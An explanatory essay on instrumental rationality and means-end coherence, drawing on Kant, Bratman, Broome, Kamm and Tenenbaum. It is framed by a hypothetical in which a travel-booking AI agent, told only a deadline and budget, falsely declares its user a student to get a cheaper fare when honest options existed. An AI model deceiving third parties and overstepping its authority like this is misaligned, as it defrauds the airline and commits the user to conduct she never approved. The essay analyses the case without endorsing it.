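# Intending ends, intending means, and the means that AI agents choose

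## What do "end", "means", "intention" and "subplan" mean here?

Instrumental rationality is the part of practical rationality that concerns taking suitable means to one's ends. Suppose someone intends to catch the 7:10 train, believes she will catch it only if she intends to skip breakfast, and has no intention of skipping breakfast. Her thinking is faulty, whether or not the train is worth catching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), philosophers largely agree that she violates some requirement. They agree much less about what the requirement is, or whether anyone has a reason to obey it.

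The question matters in practice now that people give goals to software and let it work out the steps. If intending an end commits a person to the means, it might seem that whoever supplied the goal is also committed to the software's steps, including steps nobody told them about. Whether that follows depends on a few terms that philosophers use more narrowly than people do in everyday speech.

### A trip to Lisbon

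An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from someone, then chooses and carries out steps towards it. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly defines agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools to reach specific goals. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents make plans and work with little or no human oversight.

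Some AI agents can book travel, such as Booking.com's Lola (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*). On 12 November 2026, Travelport, Mastercard and two other firms announced a live demonstration in which an agent searched for a flight, booked it, paid and obtained the ticket. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the user approved the exact booking and price before any money moved, and the system would have blocked any payment that didn't match the approval. United, however, has banned agents from booking on customers' behalf (Stoltz, 2026, *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*).

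Suppose Ana has an agent of this kind, but without an approval step. She tells it to get her to Lisbon by 18:00 on Tuesday for under €400 and gives no other instructions. The agent finds four options that would get her there in time.

| Option | Price | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Direct flight, ordinary fare | €430 | Over Ana's limit |
| Flight via Madrid | €310 | None |
| Coach and train | €250 | None |
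| Direct flight, student fare | €290 | Open to students only |

The agent books the student fare by falsely declaring that Ana is a student. It did not have to do this, because two honest routes were within the budget, and the coach and train cost €40 less than the fare it bought.

### Ends and means

An end is what a person intends to do or bring about. Philosophers use the word for both actions (travelling to Lisbon) and states of affairs (being in Lisbon), and the difference usually matters little. It can matter more when an AI agent is involved, because software can get Ana a ticket but can't travel for her.

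The details of the end matter too. Ana's end includes a time and a price, so the €430 flight would get her to Lisbon but would not achieve what she asked for. It is harder to say whether her end also includes honesty towards the airline. She didn't mention it, but most people booking a flight wouldn't think they had to.

A means is a step that helps bring the end about. In this debate, it is something a person does, chooses or intends, though in ordinary speech a means is often a tool or resource, like money, that the person might use to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of three ways a means can help. Flicking a switch causes the room to light up, playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata, and registering for a conference makes attending it possible. Ana's trip includes all three. The agent's payment causes the airline to issue a ticket, holding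 the ticket makes boarding possible, and on the Madrid route the second flight is part of the journey.

A means is necessary if the end will not come about without it, and sufficient if it would achieve the end, even if something else might too. In the encyclopedia's example, a person ought to take a job in Alaska and could get there by air or by free passage on a merchant ship. If she intends to go to Alaska but refuses to fly, she isn't obviously being irrational, because she may be planning to take the ship.

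Suppose Ana has no car and nobody to drive her. Then buying some ticket is a necessary means to her end. Going via Madrid is a sufficient means, and so is taking the coach and train. Claiming to be a student and buying the cheap fare is also sufficient, but it is objectionable in a way the other two are not, because it involves lying to the airline.

Whether a means is objectionable is separate from whether it is necessary or sufficient. Necessary means can be objectionable too, sometimes extremely so. The encyclopedia gives the example of a college where any reform needs a unanimous vote and one old don votes against everything, so the only way to improve college policy is to kill him. Ana's case is different because her agent had alternatives.

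A step is necessary only relative to some end. The false declaration is necessary for getting the student fare, so once the agent has settled on that fare, it cannot avoid the lie. But the declaration is not necessary for getting to Lisbon, because the agent could get there without the student fare. A bad enough choice early in a plan can make almost anything "necessary" for the steps that follow.

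### Intention, partial plans and subplans

Wanting something is different from intending it, and the difference shows when two things conflict. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Michael Bratman (1984) imagines wanting to play basketball and to finish a paper today, while knowing that he can't do both. It isn't irrational for him to want both, but if he *intended* to do both despite knowing this, he would be open to criticism.

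An intention is a settled commitment to an end or an action, and it guides conduct and further planning. It can exist well before the agent starts to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but hasn't opened the book yet.

Bratman explains this commitment by what intentions do for people who have limited time to think and a lot to coordinate. First, an intention settles deliberation. Once Ana intends to be in Lisbon on Tuesday, she stops weighing whether to go. She can still change her mind, but by default she won't reopen the question, as she might if she merely wanted to go. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman describes someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds, on arriving, that the tickets cost more than expected. That might be a reason to reconsider,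 but reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans built around the first one. It may therefore be reasonable to watch the play even if a fresh look would have favoured the concert.

Bratman's main example, which is close to Ana's, shows the other two roles. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This intention poses a problem about means, namely how to get from the hotel to the airport. The afternoon limo would solve it, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limo before comparing it with anything else. Prior intentions rule out conflicting options in this way, and Bratman calls them a "filter of admissibility". He weighs speed and convenience against cost only among the options that pass the filter, such as a cab or a bus taken after he sees his friend.

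The intention to fly home is a partial plan, an intention for an end whose steps are not yet all settled. Meeting the friend and then taking a cab to the airport would be a subplan, a set of steps that fills in part of it. Bratman asks only that a person's subplans be as extensive as the person believes the plan requires by now. Someone whose subplans fall short of that lacks means-end coherence, which is the fit that rationality supposedly demands between the ends a person intends, their beliefs about means, and the means they intend.

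Intending is also narrower than trying. In another of Bratman's cases, a person plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and each game has a target to hit. The player knows that hitting both targets is impossible, because the machines will shut down if both are about to be hit at once. Each target is hard to hit and there is a reward for hitting either, so trying for both is sensible. But if trying to hit a target always meant intending to hit it, the player would have two intentions that they know cannot both succeed, which would be irrational. Bratman concludes that a person can try for something, and even achieve it intentionally, without intending that very thing.

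Not all philosophers accept this picture of intention as a distinct state of mind. Some reduce intentions to desires and beliefs. Others, following Elizabeth Anscombe, think that to intend an action is already to be in the process of doing it, even if little or no progress is visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the view that intention is a mental state the prevalent one. Bratman's version of that view suits delegation particularly well because it deals with plans that have gaps.

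Ana has settled on the end, a deadline and a budget, but she leaves most of her plan for the agent to fill in. The agent's subplan is to claim student status, pay €290 and collect the ticket, and Ana did none of the reasoning that led to it. Her case differs from Bratman's, in which the person with the Sunday flight also chooses between the cab and the bus, so his other intentions can filter the options. Ana may well have a standing intention to deal honestly with companies. If she had been choosing, that intention would have ruled out the student fare before she looked at the price. But the agent has no information about that intention, so it can't filter the agent's options.

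### Kant's formula

Modern discussion of the requirement owes a good deal to a sentence in Immanuel Kant's eighteenth-century *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant wrote that a person who wills an end also wills, to the extent that reason governs their actions, "the means that are indispensably necessary to it that are in his control".

The sentence has more qualifications than people tend to remember. It covers only indispensable means, so it doesn't support choosing Madrid over the coach. It allows that people can fail to will the means when reason isn't governing their actions. It also covers only means "in his control". Lee's *Kant on the Hypothetical Imperative* breaks the sentence into several conditions and lists this one separately. The formula therefore does not apply to a means that is indispensable but outside the person's control.

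Kant defends the formula by arguing that to will something as *my* effect is already to think of myself as acting to cause it, and so as using the means. His example is dividing a line into two equal parts. I have to learn from geometry that I must draw two arcs from the line's endpoints. But if I know that this is the only way, and I fully will the result, then in willing it I already will drawing the arcs. Kant calls this last step analytic because it follows from what willing an end is.

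Kant is describing someone who uses the compasses himself. Ana could buy a ticket herself or tell an agent to buy one, so buying a ticket is in some sense in her control. It is much less clear that a declaration that software makes to an airline without her knowledge is in her control in the sense Kant had in mind.

The formula also doesn't distinguish good means from bad ones, or good ends from bad ones. Kant says that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's instructions for killing one are of equal worth as instructions, since each serves its purpose perfectly. If Ana's lie is wrong, the reason must come from something other than instrumental rationality.

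### Three things "transmission" can mean

Philosophers say that reasons "transmit" from ends to means, and it is natural to stretch the word until it covers nearly any way in which an end might carry its means along with it. At least three separate claims can hide behind it:

1. A reason for an end gives a reason for the means to it. This is the transmission of reasons proper.
2. Rationality requires someone who intends an end to intend the means. This is the demand for means-end coherence, in a rough form that needs several more conditions.
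3. The means belong to whoever set the end, so that the steps count as that person's own.

Someone can have coherent intentions without having a reason to carry them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war, intends to start one, and knows that intending to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes are coherent, but he has no reason to press it on any view that ties reasons to what is actually worth achieving. Someone can also have a reason to act before forming any relevant intention. If Ana's brother is getting married in Lisbon on Tuesday evening, she has a reason to be there, and so presumably a reason to buy a ticket, even if she hasn't yet decided to go and so has no intention for buying one to cohere with.

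Ownership is different again, because it concerns whose step something is, and a person can have a reason for a step that isn't theirs. The wedding gives Ana a reason to take the flight via Madrid, but nobody booked that flight. So someone who argues that the lie to the airline is Ana's because she wanted to get to Lisbon needs more than her reasons for going. Nor did coherence require her to intend the lie because she intended the trip, since she could have got there via Madrid without telling the airline anything false.

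## What exactly does means-end coherence require?

So far means-end coherence has had only a rough statement, that someone who intends an end must also intend the means. The rule can't cover every means, as the choice between flying and sailing to Alaska showed. A natural first repair is to limit it to necessary means:

> If you intend an end, intend every means you believe necessary for it.

This gives the right answer about the woman who wants to catch the 7:10 train, but it also implies that many sensible people are irrational.

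### The dentist, the donkey and the hospital bed

A dentist intends to remove a tooth and believes she can't do so without causing pain. The rule above would require her to intend to cause pain, but she doesn't need to, since the pain will come whether she intends it or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that she would be irrational if she did not intend to use her instruments, because the tooth won't come out unless she intends to use them.

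One might object that pain is a side effect of pulling teeth, not a means. This objection doesn't apply to an example from John Broome, whose version of the requirement is the most precise. A traveller intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and has to be awake at six. Her neighbour's donkey brays at six every morning and always wakes her. Being awake makes catching the flight possible, so it is a means in the ordinary sense, yet she doesn't need to intend it. In an earlier version, from Broome (2005), *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, the Queen has a plane to catch at ten and must be awake at six. She intends to get up at five to feed the corgis, so she will be awake at six anyway.

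Waking up happens to a person, so another possible repair is to limit the rule to means that are actions. Broome has a counterexample to this too, adapted from the moral philosopher Frances Kamm. A doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain with morphine, and believes that the necessary dose will also kill the patient. She also intends to admit someone new. The hospital has no spare beds and she can't move living patients out, so she believes she can admit the new patient only by killing an existing one. Killing a patient is an action, but the doctor doesn't have to intend it, because she believes she will kill a patient anyway as a side effect of relieving the pain.

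*An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez 2020) reports an overwhelming consensus that people in cases like these need not be irrational. But whether the doctor is irrational depends on what she believes. If she learns that the patient will survive the dose, she can no longer count on a free bed, so she must either intend to kill someone or stop intending to admit the new patient. Rationality in this thin sense permits either option, so only morality rules out the killing.

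### Broome's Instrumental Requirement

Broome's response is to ask what the person believes about her own intention. His Instrumental Requirement, from the 2013 book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, concerns a person A, a time t, an end e and a means m. In the form that Núñez gives, it has three conditions:

1. A intends at t that e.
2. A believes at t that without m, e would not come about, and that the absence of m would be the reason.
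3. A believes at t that m would not come about unless she herself intended it then, and that the absence of her intention would be the reason.

Rationality requires of A that, if all three hold, she intends at t that m.

To put this in symbols, let R stand for "rationality requires of A that", I for "A intends at t that" and B for "A believes at t that". Let x ⇝ y mean "if x were so, then because of that y would be so". With ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the requirement is:

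**R[ (Ie ∧ B(¬m ⇝ ¬e) ∧ B(¬Im ⇝ ¬m)) → Im ]**

The R stands outside the whole conditional, so this is a wide-scope requirement. It forbids a combination of attitudes but doesn't specify which of them to change.

Broome calls a means that meets the second condition "implied" by the end. The third condition is the up-to-you clause. The traveller to Venice believes that her trip depends on being awake at six, so the second condition holds. She doesn't believe that being awake depends on her intending it, so the third fails, and she can satisfy the requirement without intending to be awake. The third condition also fails for the doctor. Buying a ticket normally meets both conditions, so a traveller who intends to fly but doesn't intend to buy one violates the requirement. The words "she herself" also rule out means that someone else will carry out. If the traveller's sister is going to buy the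 ticket regardless, the purchase isn't up to the traveller in Broome's sense.

The phrase "because of that" is less obviously useful. Broome's 2005 formula used a plain "only if" instead: N believes that e is so only if m is so, and that m is so only if she intends it. He thought then that the second clause made it unnecessary to say that m was a means to e. But "only if" can also describe a mere correlation. Suppose a man intends to buy a yacht. Knowing his own tastes, he believes that he will buy the yacht only if he buys a captain's hat. The hat shop closes for good in five minutes, so he will buy the hat only if he intends to now. The 2005 formula requires him to intend to buy the hat, but the 2013 requirement does not, since he doesn't think going without the hat would stop him from buying the yacht. If he never forms the intention, something may be wrong with his predictions, but he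 isn't neglecting a means.

Similarly, Broome concludes that valid inference between the contents of a person's thoughts can't be enough to make practical reasoning correct. Someone might think "I shall visit Venice" and "If I visit Venice, I shall buy a ticket to Venice", and conclude "I shall buy a ticket to Venice", which looks like good instrumental reasoning. But the same logical pattern can lead a visitor to foresee meeting the city's handbag sellers without coming to intend it.

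Other philosophers often combine Broome's two beliefs into one. In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, Brunero uses the formula that rationality requires that, if someone intends to X and believes they will X only if they intend to Y, they intend to Y. The difference is usually harmless, but a distracted person who intends to take a trip might believe that the trip depends on a ticket, and that the ticket depends on her intending to buy one, without putting the two together. Broome's requirement already applies to her, but the shorter formula doesn't apply until she concludes that she will take the trip only if she intends to buy a ticket.

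Núñez gives some reason to think the up-to-you clause is more than a patch for a few odd examples, by making the same change to the rule against intending two ends that you believe are incompatible. In Bratman's example, a video-game player shoots at two targets knowing that he can't hit both. This is a problem for the rule if trying for a target always involves intending to hit it. Núñez proposes a weaker rule: if you intend one end, don't intend another when you believe that *intending* the second would prevent the first. The player isn't sure of hitting anything, so he can shoot at both without breaking this rule. If one target were so easy that intending to hit it would guarantee a hit, intending to hit both would be self-defeating, and the weaker rule would forbid it. Núñez doesn't claim that this rule is the correct one, only that the existing counterexamples don't refute it.

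### When does the intention have to exist?

The word "then" in Broome's third condition also matters, for a reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Kieran Setiya. Suppose a student starting a doctorate intends to earn the degree, and believes that once she has finished her dissertation she will have to intend to submit some final paperwork. It isn't clear that she is incoherent if she declines to intend this now, because she may trust that she will intend it when the time comes. The requirement therefore applies only when a person believes that she has to have the intention *now*. Joseph Raz notes that opportunities for instrumental incoherence may be very rare as a result.

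Brunero describes a swimmer who intends to race tomorrow and believes that to do so he must intend to register online. He has long believed this, and other people have pointed it out to him. The registration window is about to close, so he can't put off the decision, but he still doesn't intend to register. Brunero counts this as a central case of instrumental irrationality.

He allows so much time for reflection because people can't change their minds instantly. A swimmer who learned about registration two seconds ago deserves a grace period, though Brunero doubts that anyone can say exactly how long it should be, beyond ruling out excessive slowness. The doctoral student can wait for a different reason. She doesn't need the intention yet, whereas the swimmer already needs it and is still forming it.

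Read strictly, Broome's formula gives a person no time to bring her attitudes into line, since every clause concerns the same moment t. It describes how her attitudes should fit together at that moment and doesn't explain how she gets them to fit. In *Synchronic requirements and diachronic permissions* (2015), Broome says she does this by reasoning, which follows permissions that extend over time. He also says that these permissions don't correspond systematically to the requirements, so it is a puzzle how reasoning reliably leads people to satisfy the requirements.

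### Belief that falls short of certainty

People can believe something while admitting a small chance that it's false. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from Núñez's work, someone believes that the only way to arrive on time is to steal a neighbour's car, which she refuses to do. She also thinks she has a very small chance of getting there on time by bicycle. Núñez worries that she might rationally intend to be on time and set off on the bicycle, even though she doesn't intend the means she believes is necessary.

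Applying the requirement only to people who are *certain* that a means is necessary would exempt almost everyone. A traveller can always imagine an airline mistakenly letting her board without a ticket, and that possibility shouldn't excuse her from intending to buy one.

The encyclopedia suggests instead that the cyclist may have the *goal* of being on time without intending to be on time. Bratman similarly said that his video-game player tries to hit each target without intending to hit it. The suggestion seems right for the cyclist, because she believes that she will be on time only if she steals the car and knows that she isn't going to steal it. If she puts those thoughts together, she will expect to be late. She can still pedal hard and hope, but she can't plan the rest of her morning on the assumption that she will be there at nine, as she could if she intended to be. The drawback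 is that philosophers then have to tell goals from intentions to say whether the requirement applies.

### Kamm's argument about intending the means

Kamm states her conclusion more boldly than Broome does. She holds that a rational agent need not intend the means to their end. Liao's *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* describes her main example, a party. The hosts want to have fun, but they know the party will leave a big mess, and they won't hold it if they have to clean up alone. They foresee that their friends will feel indebted and therefore help, so they go ahead. On Kamm's account, they hold the party *because* their friends will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted.

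Philosophers have long distinguished effects that a person intends from effects that she merely foresees, and the doctrine of double effect depends on this distinction. Kamm adds a third relation, acting because an effect will occur, and so calls her view the doctrine of triple effect.

Two more of her examples concern means that are physically necessary. A builder wants a house on plot A, but it requires a hole in the ground, and digging one just for the house would cost too much. Then she gets a contract to build an apartment complex next door on plot B. The blasting for that job will also make a hole in plot A, so she buys the bricks for her house. In the other example, someone intends to open a bottle of wine and needs a corkscrew. She is about to bring in the dessert, and somebody has left a corkscrew on the tray. She can intend to open the wine without intending to bring in the corkscrew,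 even if she thinks it would be wrong to make any extra effort to get one.

All three examples fit Broome's requirement. The guests will feel indebted, the hole will appear and the corkscrew will arrive, and each person believes this will happen without her intending it, so the means isn't up to her in Broome's sense. Kamm's examples are therefore less radical than her slogan sounds. The hosts still have to intend to invite people, and the builder still has to intend to buy bricks.

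Kamm goes further than Broome on what it takes to intend something. Under a popular test, a person intends an effect if she would have refused to act had her action not produced it. The hosts wouldn't hold the party without the indebtedness, so the test implies that they intend the indebtedness, but Kamm rejects the test. Broome's requirement doesn't depend on her being right, because it covers only when a person *must* intend a means, and someone can intend a means that she didn't have to.

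Kamm also applies the distinction to moral cases, where it is more contentious. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop Case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can turn it onto a side track that loops back towards them, but a person on the loop will stop the trolley, and die. Many people think that turning it is permissible. Kamm's explanation is that the agent turns the trolley because it will hit the one, without intending that it does. To show that the intention is missing, she uses Bratman's account of what intentions do. The agent doesn't look for ways of hitting the one, wouldn't necessarily try another way if this one failed, and could consistently try to push the one out of danger.

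Liao replies with the case of a man at a party whose mortal enemy asks him to pass the nuts. The man happens to realise that his enemy has an allergy and that the nuts will kill him, and he passes them. He never looked for a way to kill his enemy, and we can suppose that he wouldn't try again if the enemy decided not to eat any, but he still intends to kill him. I think this is a good objection to the first two of Kamm's tests. Liao also argues that the agent in the Loop Case simply wants to save the five from the trolley, and has no separate end of stopping it from hitting them from the front.

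If Liao is right, the agent in the Loop Case may well intend the hit, but it doesn't follow that rationality *required* her to intend it, since she believed that turning the trolley would cause it anyway. In a variant that Kamm calls the Extra Push Case, by contrast, the trolley will jump over the one person and come back round to the five unless the agent gives it an additional push, which has no other use. Kamm accepts that giving the push would involve intending to hit the one, and says that an agent who turns the trolley need not be willing to give it. But if the agent intends to save the five and believes that they will live only if she intends the push, then by Broome's requirement she must either intend it or give up saving them, and Kamm's distinction doesn't change that.

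Kamm (2008), in *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, restates her view by distinguishing refusing to act unless you achieve two goals from refusing to act unless something will defeat a bad effect of achieving your one goal. She would say the hosts' refusal is of the second kind, because fun is their only goal and the guests' help stops the mess from spoiling it.

### Bratman's broader requirement

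The discussion so far concerns necessary means, but people often have several adequate options and need only one. Bratman's traveller intends to fly home on Sunday and can take either a cab or a bus to the airport. Neither is necessary, so Broome's requirement never obliges him to intend either one. He could stand in the hotel lobby, still intending to fly, until it was too late for both.

Bratman has a narrow requirement much like Broome's. If someone intends an end and believes that a means is necessary and that it requires an intention, then as long as those beliefs stay the same, he must either intend the means or give up the end. Bratman also has the broader requirement, mentioned earlier, that a person's subplans be as extensive as he believes the plan requires by now. ("Narrow" and "broad" here describe how many cases a requirement covers, not whether it has narrow or wide scope.)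 The broader requirement explains what is wrong in the lobby case, because it requires the traveller to settle on some way of getting to the airport, though he may choose which.

The narrow requirement alone does not give this result. Treating "get to the airport somehow" as the necessary means fails because the man in the lobby does intend to get there somehow. Treating choosing a way as the necessary means also fails, because a person can intend to choose and still keep dithering.

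The words "by now" also allow for delay. The traveller can leave the question open on Friday, which is often wise, since he will know more about the traffic by Sunday. But if the only bus will sell out on Friday night and he can't afford a cab, he has to decide before then.

In the 2005 paper, Broome mentions another requirement, that people intend whatever they believe is the *best* means to an end they intend. This is more demanding than Bratman's requirement when one option is better, because a traveller who thinks the cab is best can't choose the bus. When two options are equally good, there is no best means to intend, and only Bratman's requirement requires him to choose one.

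### Tenenbaum on sufficient means

Sergio Tenenbaum's "extended theory of instrumental rationality", from his 2020 book *Rational Powers in Action*, departs further from Broome. It starts from what a person is intentionally doing, such as writing a book, whereas the other accounts start from an intention to do it. As Brunero sets it out, an agent reasons from pursuing an end to pursuing means that would together be sufficient for it, or that would contribute to it. When she realises that her ends can't all be achieved, she gives up at least one of the conflicting ends. Exercising instrumental rationality is itself acting intentionally, and the theory has no other basic principles.

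Tenenbaum draws a minimum standard from this. Anyone pursuing an end must also pursue at least one means sufficient for it, and she is irrational if she knows she isn't doing so. Requiring her to pursue every sufficient means would be an obvious mistake. A person who intends to donate to a charity can post a cheque or put cash in a box, and she isn't irrational for ignoring the box if she posts the cheque.

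Brunero has two objections. The first is that the theory applies only once someone has begun to act. The swimmer who intends to race but not to register may have done nothing about the race yet, so he isn't *pursuing* it. Tenenbaum can answer that actions have gaps in them. Someone baking a cake is still baking it while she checks on the cat, and perhaps an action can begin with a gap, when the person forms the intention. Brunero replies that the swimmer may never do anything towards racing. Then there is no action for the gap to be part of, but the swimmer is still irrational. Brunero suggests letting intentions about the future count as starting points alongside intentional actions, which would leave most of the theory as it is.

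His second objection involves Patty, the new chair of a philosophy department, who wants the dean's permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work, but it is against her principles. Instead she lobbies committee members and writes a detailed request, though she isn't sure these efforts will succeed. Blackmail is the only means she believes sufficient, and she knowingly refuses it. She is therefore irrational by Tenenbaum's standard, yet she seems sensible.

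Tenenbaum's book suggests a reply. Someone who is unwilling to use the means she knows to be sufficient should revise her end, and *trying* to get a hire is a different end from getting one. Lobbying is sufficient for trying. Brunero finds four problems with this:

- Patty would say that she is pursuing a hire. She isn't pursuing an attempt.
- In her department, the chair automatically joins the hiring committee once the dean approves a hire. Getting a hire is therefore incompatible with staying off the committee, and the theory should tell her to give up one of those ends. But *trying* to get a hire is compatible with staying off the committee, so the theory no longer says so.
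- If the lobbying succeeds, an observer would naturally say that Patty had been getting a hire all along, and Tenenbaum has to deny it.
- The reply excuses too many people. Suppose the mathematics department offers to give up a position so that Patty can hire her logician, and all she has to do is walk over and collect the paperwork. She has an intense phobia of the mathematics building, so she refuses and lobbies the committee instead. She is just as unwilling to use the sufficient means as before, but this time she does seem irrational.

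The last problem is the most serious. The two Pattys differ in whether they have a good reason for refusing, and Tenenbaum's principles don't specify which reasons are good. The encyclopedia's answer about the cyclist also replaces an intention with something weaker, but it doesn't face the same problem. The cyclist's goal is still to be on time, so the answer doesn't make the attempt itself her end. She also believes that theft is the *only* way to be on time, whereas Patty thinks her lobbying might work.

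Brunero's formula doesn't explain what is wrong with the phobic Patty, however. She doesn't believe that the paperwork is necessary, so she satisfies the demand to intend necessary means. He allows that there are probably other requirements of instrumental rationality, and Broome's remark about best means may supply the one he needs. The phobic Patty presumably believes that collecting the paperwork is the best way to get her logician, while the principled Patty doesn't believe that about blackmail. This explanation works only if "best" takes account of moral objections as well as effectiveness, and it would fail if the phobia had convinced Patty that lobbying was better.

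### A checklist

Someone breaks the core requirement about necessary means only if every condition in the table holds. The swimmer meets them all as the registration window closes. The man dithering in the lobby and Patty, who has a phobia, don't, so whatever is wrong with them must be a violation of one of the broader requirements.

| Condition | Someone who doesn't meet it |
|---|---|
| She intends the end, and doesn't merely want it or try for it | The cyclist, if being on time is only her goal |
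| She believes that the end depends on this particular means | The donor who ignores the cash box |
| She believes that the means won't come about unless she herself intends it | The dentist, the traveller with the donkey, the doctor |
| She believes that she has to intend it now | The doctoral student |
| She has had time to form the intention | A swimmer who has only just heard about registration |
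| She doesn't intend the means | A traveller who intends to buy her ticket |

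## Does intending an end oblige a person to intend the means?

Saying that someone who intends an end is "committed" to the means can be a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that she ought to take the means, or at least has some reason to. The weak claim is that her attitudes won't fit together until she either intends the means or changes something else. Only the weak claim is true of a madman who intends to start a nuclear war, because he has no reason to take the means.

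Even the weaker claim has two versions, which differ in where the words "rationality requires" go.

### Narrow and wide scope

Broome's formula puts R, for "rationality requires of A that", before everything else. One could instead put the end and the beliefs before R. In the formulas below, N stands for the two beliefs in Broome's conditions, which together amount roughly to believing that e will come about only if A intends m. As before, I stands for "A intends that".

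> **Narrow scope:** (Ie ∧ N) → R(Im)
>
> If A intends e and has the beliefs N, then rationality requires A to intend m.

> **Wide scope:** R[(Ie ∧ N) → Im]
>
> Rationality requires of A that, if A intends e and has the beliefs N, then A intends m.

The narrow-scope and wide-scope readings hardly differ in ordinary English, but they differ in how someone can comply if she has the end and the relevant beliefs without intending the means. On the narrow-scope reading, she can comply only by intending the means. On the wide-scope reading, she can also comply by giving up the end or one of the beliefs, because any of these changes makes the required conditional true. Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out in *Structural Rationality* that the wide-scope requirement can be stated without an "if", as a ban on a combination of attitudes: R[¬(Ie ∧ N ∧ ¬Im)].

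### The ruler and his rival

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the choice matters with the case of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The narrow-scope reading leads quickly to trouble:

1. The ruler has this end and this belief.
2. If someone has such an end and such a belief, rationality requires him to intend the means.
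3. So rationality requires the ruler to intend to kill his rival.
4. People ought to do what rationality requires of them.
5. So the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival.

Philosophers call this bootstrapping because the ruler seems to have created a duty to plan a murder just by intending to keep power.

A mere reason to intend the means can't explain why there is always something wrong with intending an end, believing that a means is necessary, and not intending that means. This is a problem for weakening the conclusion to say that the ruler has only *some* reason to intend the killing, which stronger reasons outweigh. Way applies this weaker conclusion to a milder case in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*. You are at a fair, you intend to ride the rollercoaster, and you believe that you must stand in line to ride it. Even if you ought not to be at the fair,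 it isn't very odd to say that you have some reason to stand in line. But people fail to act on some reason or other all the time without doing anything wrong, so having some reason to stand in line doesn't explain what is wrong with intending to ride and not intending to stand in line.

The weaker conclusion also implies that people can give themselves new reasons by choosing worse ends. In a case that Kiesewetter and Worsnip adapt from Stephen Darwall, Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver. If ends create reasons for means, Jo now has a reason to use a cleaver that she would not have if she were less cruel.

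The argument about the ruler also depends on step 4, which someone could reject while accepting the narrow-scope reading. Niko Kolodny, for example, takes bootstrapping to show that coherence has no such authority over what people ought to do. Defenders of the wide-scope reading object to step 2. They say the ruler could give up his throne without being irrational.

### Broome's answer

Broome, an early defender of the wide-scope reading, distinguished requirements of this kind from reasons in *Normative requirements* (1999). The requirement on the ruler is strict, in that other considerations can't outweigh it as they can a reason. He is at fault for as long as he intends to stay in power and believes he must kill to do so, but doesn't intend to kill. The requirement is also relative, because it concerns only how his attitudes fit together. It doesn't support the killing or the ambition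 behind it, and he can satisfy it by giving up his intention to stay in power.

This answer would be incomplete if the ruler's intention were itself a reason to do what serves it. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, argues that intentions are not reasons, and Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, quotes the main cases. Suppose that the reasons against your going to Paris slightly outweigh the reasons for it, but you add them up wrongly and decide to go. You notice the mistake before you have invested anything in the trip. If your intention were a reason to go, it might tip the balance, and you should then stick to a decision that you know you made in error. Broome thinks you should change your mind, since the intention "does not count one whit" in favour of going. If you had already bought a ticket that you couldn't return, the ticket might well affect what you should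 do, but the intention still wouldn't.

Broome's other case involves an act that you have no reason either to do or to avoid. If intentions are reasons, deciding to do it gives you a reason to do it, and since you have no reason against it, you ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that a mere decision could have this effect.

In *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Brunero writes that Mark Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard think intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means, while T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang think intentions matter only as tie-breakers. Brunero argues that bootstrapping is a problem for both views.

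Piller defends the idea that attitudes can be reasons. He points out that a promise gives you a reason you didn't have before, and that nobody finds this mysterious. He also describes someone who can help only one of two equally deserving people, and decides to toss a coin and help the first if it lands heads. Once it has landed heads, she has a strong reason to help the first person, even though she could just as well have assigned heads to the second. This is a good reply to Broome's second case, though her reason seems to come largely from fairness. If she had simply picked one of them without a lottery, it isn't clear that changing her mind would wrong anyone.

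Piller concedes the Paris case, however. He argues that irrational intentions don't count as reasons, just as an unfounded belief doesn't support what follows from it. The ruler's intention to stay in power then gives him no reason to kill his rival, provided that the intention is irrational. But this makes the ruler's incoherence harder to explain. If he intends to stay in power and does nothing about the killing he thinks necessary, his planning is faulty however bad the end is, and an intention that gives him no reason can't explain the fault.

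### Why the conclusion doesn't detach

Logicians say that a conclusion "detaches" when it can stand on its own, without the "if" it started under. Writing p for the end and the beliefs, and q for the intention to take the means, the two readings give these arguments:

| | Narrow scope | Wide scope |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | p → R(q) | R(p → q) |
| Fact | p | p |
| Conclusion | R(q) | R(q) |
| Valid? | Yes | No |

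The narrow-scope argument is ordinary modus ponens. The wide-scope argument needs an extra principle: if p is true and rationality requires that p → q, then rationality requires q. Kiesewetter and Worsnip call this factual detachment and note that philosophers widely reject it. For a counterexample, suppose a hotel requires guests either to leave by noon or to pay for another night. If a guest is still in her room at eleven, it doesn't follow that she must pay, because she can still leave.

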